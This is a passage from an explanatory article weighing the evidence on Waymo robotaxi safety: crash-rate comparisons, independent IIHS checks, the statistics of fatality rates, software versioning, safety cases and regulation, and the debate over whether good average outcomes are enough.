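| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals in the table are calculated from Waymo's crash counts using the exact Poisson method, which is standard for rare events, and treat the human rate as exactly known. For serious injuries, the figures imply three Waymo crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The interval is wide because there were only three crashes, but even its lower end is a large reduction.

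The benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It includes passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, except freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo counts every qualifying crash regardless of fault.

Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. Waymo doesn't apply this correction to the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

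These are Waymo's own calculations. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to 56.7 million miles, and Kusano works for Waymo. Anyone can download the crash list and mileage, but the mileage also comes from the company.

### What outsiders found

The most substantial outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Its researchers read the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its injury-crash rate was 81%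 lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

The IIHS results varied by city. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures are compatible, because IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property and used an earlier period, but they would give readers very different impressions of Waymo's safety there if seen alone.

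IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and it could not calculate crash rates for the other companies because they don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. It can therefore include every company that files federal reports, but it can't show whether any of them crashes less often than human drivers do.

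Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, rejects the confident claims of the technology's supporters. Gizmodo's *Maybe we should pump the brakes* objects that much of the evidence comes from Waymo itself. Asked about that objection in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, Timothy Lee, who writes Understanding AI, agreed that outsiders should do more of the analysis but could think of no obvious crash data that Waymo was withholding. The IIHS study has since weakened the objection, though one study of data up to 2024 can't verify the figures for 2026.

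Another criticism is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so a robotaxi could beat it and still do worse than a sober driver in a new car. Waymo partly answers this with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which it carried out with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, which suggests that the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Waymo says it can't make the same comparison for sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

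Waymo's cars also drive empty between trips, so they sometimes have fewer people in them to be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as crashes that injured someone.

The breakdown by crash type partly indicates where the benefit comes from. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. Rear-end collisions were reduced much less, to 88 from a predicted 169. The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, suggests why. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that Waymo probably could not have prevented most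 of them.

### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so measuring their rate takes more miles. If a fleet has fatal crashes at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−λn), which is about 5% when λn is 3. If a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, its developer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

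Human driving in the United States results in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it is no worse, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles (3 ÷ 0.000000012) without a death. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that this might take 20 years. Waymo (2026) said in June that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, a rate that would take it to 250 million in little over a year.

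Waymo has passed that distance, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and says Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them. The first two happened within the area and period of Waymo's comparison. With two fatal crashes, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 6.3/n, or 2.3 per 100 million miles. That is almost twice the human figure of 1.2, so Waymo can't yet rule out being worse than human drivers on this measure.

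The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo. The human figure counts each death once, even if several vehicles were involved, while a fleet's record includes every fatal crash in which one of its cars was hit. The right benchmark would be vehicles involved in fatal crashes per mile, which is higher. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

Measuring the fatal crash rate to within 20% takes far longer, because a fleet would need about 96 fatal crashes, or 8 billion miles at the human rate. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) also argues for waiting for billions of miles before trusting the trend.

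### Miles driven by different software

The arithmetic assumes that the same software drove all the miles. But Waymo updates its software regularly, and an update can change how every car in the fleet behaves. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects that earlier versions drove most of Waymo's miles, so those miles may not predict how safe the current version is.

Waymo replies that researchers often pool data across versions, and even across manufacturers, when they study technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Its fleet is also growing, so recent miles make up a large share of the total. Dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group for reliable statistics.

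Waymo can judge a single release on serious injuries sooner than on deaths. Suppose a release stays on the road for nine weeks and covers 36 million miles. Human drivers would have about 7.6 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so if the release had none, that would be good evidence that it was safer. But if it had no deaths, that would show only that its death rate was below 8.3 per 100 million miles, about seven times the human rate. By the time Waymo had enough miles to judge the release on deaths, it would have replaced it several times.

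Independent driving tests are another option. Testers can repeat them for each release, which could show whether the system has lost any skill the tests cover. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested. It crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown dangerous situations. The study doesn't show how a commercial robotaxi would perform.

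### Safety cases and the rules that require them

Waymo judges whether a new release is safe enough before deploying it, based on its safety case and the tests that support it. It uses crash statistics afterwards as a check, rather than presenting them as proof that the release is safe enough. In an earlier paper on its crash rates, Waymo called them a "directional" indicator, to be read alongside other methods.

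In our example, the top claim in a safety case might be that the car can pass stopped vehicles without unreasonable risk. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the car detects cyclists in the opposite lane and that it leaves room for an opening door. Each needs evidence, such as results from simulation or a test track. A reviewer can then look for claims that lack support.

A network can be part of a safety case even if nobody can explain its decisions, but some understanding helps. If the evidence comes from tests with 10,000 simulated vans, the developer has to argue that those vans represent the ones the car will encounter. That argument is weaker if the developer doesn't know whether the network responds to the van, its shadow or its hazard lights, because the tests may not have varied the detail it relies on.

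UL 4600 is the main standard for such arguments. UL, a US safety standards organisation, published it in 2020, and Koopman wrote much of the first draft. It lists topics that a safety case for an autonomous product should cover, including machine learning, maintenance and how people might misuse the product. It doesn't set an acceptable crash rate or prescribe a technology. It also calls for independent assessment and for continued monitoring on the road, so that the developer learns when one of its claims is false. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires it.

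Governments differ in what they require. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to document their safety concept and submit it to an audit. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, which a UN working party approved in draft in January 2026, would explicitly require a safety case. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require documents, tests and an audit of safety management, which together are roughly equivalent to a safety case. The EU rules also suggest a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. To demonstrate that from road data alone, a fleet would need to drive 30 million hours without a death, so manufacturers have to rely on other evidence before launch.

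The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and leaves the details to later regulations. The government's code of practice for trials, which is guidance, already calls for a safety case. In April 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed requiring a safety case in permit applications. None of these measures requires a developer to explain every decision its network makes.

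### Are good outcomes enough?

Those who think measured outcomes are enough can point out that society already judges human drivers this way. An examiner watches a learner drive and can't inspect the learner's brain. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. NetChoice, a technology industry group, argues that Waymo's results are measured and published continually for anyone to check. Waymo also cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. On this view, requiring an explanation before deployment would lead to more deaths.

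Koopman objects that a good average can hide a situation in which the car is reliably dangerous. Suppose a robotaxi has 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in nearly all situations, but ten times as many in one situation that accounts for 0.5% of human injury crashes. It would still have about 80% fewer injury crashes overall. The school bus fault would not have affected Waymo's crash rates, because no collision resulted.

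Koopman proposes a stricter standard, that a robotaxi should be at least as safe in any specific situation as a careful and competent human driver. If it can't meet this standard in a clear-cut situation, he thinks the developer should keep it out of that situation until it can. He wants evidence that each repair worked, but he doesn't demand a full account of the network. In his view, Waymo's safety argument collapsed when its school bus fixes failed. He also says that Waymo's explanation of the fault doesn't fit the videos, since many of the cars neither stopped nor slowed for the bus.

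Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former safety adviser to NHTSA, took a similar position for different reasons in a 2023 essay for IEEE Spectrum. She argued that automation moves human error from the driver to the people who write the software, rather than removing it. She also warned that the failures of learned systems are hard to predict.

Waymo's figures partly address Koopman's objection. They divide crashes into eleven types, and Waymo does no worse than the benchmark in any type for which the website shows results. But types such as "pedestrian" and "intersection" are too broad to reveal a problem with school buses, and the comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes.

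Koopman's standard has difficulties too. Even a very safe driver will do worse than average in some situations if they are defined narrowly enough, so a regulator would have to decide how narrow they can be. Restricting robotaxis would also lead to more injuries. On Waymo's figures for Austin, there would be nearly three more injury crashes for every million miles that passengers travelled with human drivers instead. Koopman concedes that comparing robotaxis with people one incident at a time may not be best on purely utilitarian grounds, but he expects the public to demand it.

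The comparison with medicine supports both sides. A drug stays the same after its trials, whereas driving software keeps changing, so approval of one version is weaker evidence about the next. Regulators also don't excuse serious harm to an identifiable group just because a drug helps most patients. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects, and countries withdrew it in the early 1960s. The US approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, with strict controls to prevent its use in pregnancy. Researchers did not identify the protein through which it causes the defects until 2010. Regulators could restrict the drug decades earlier because they knew who was at risk. Austin's school district likewise knew who was at risk when it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school travel hours.
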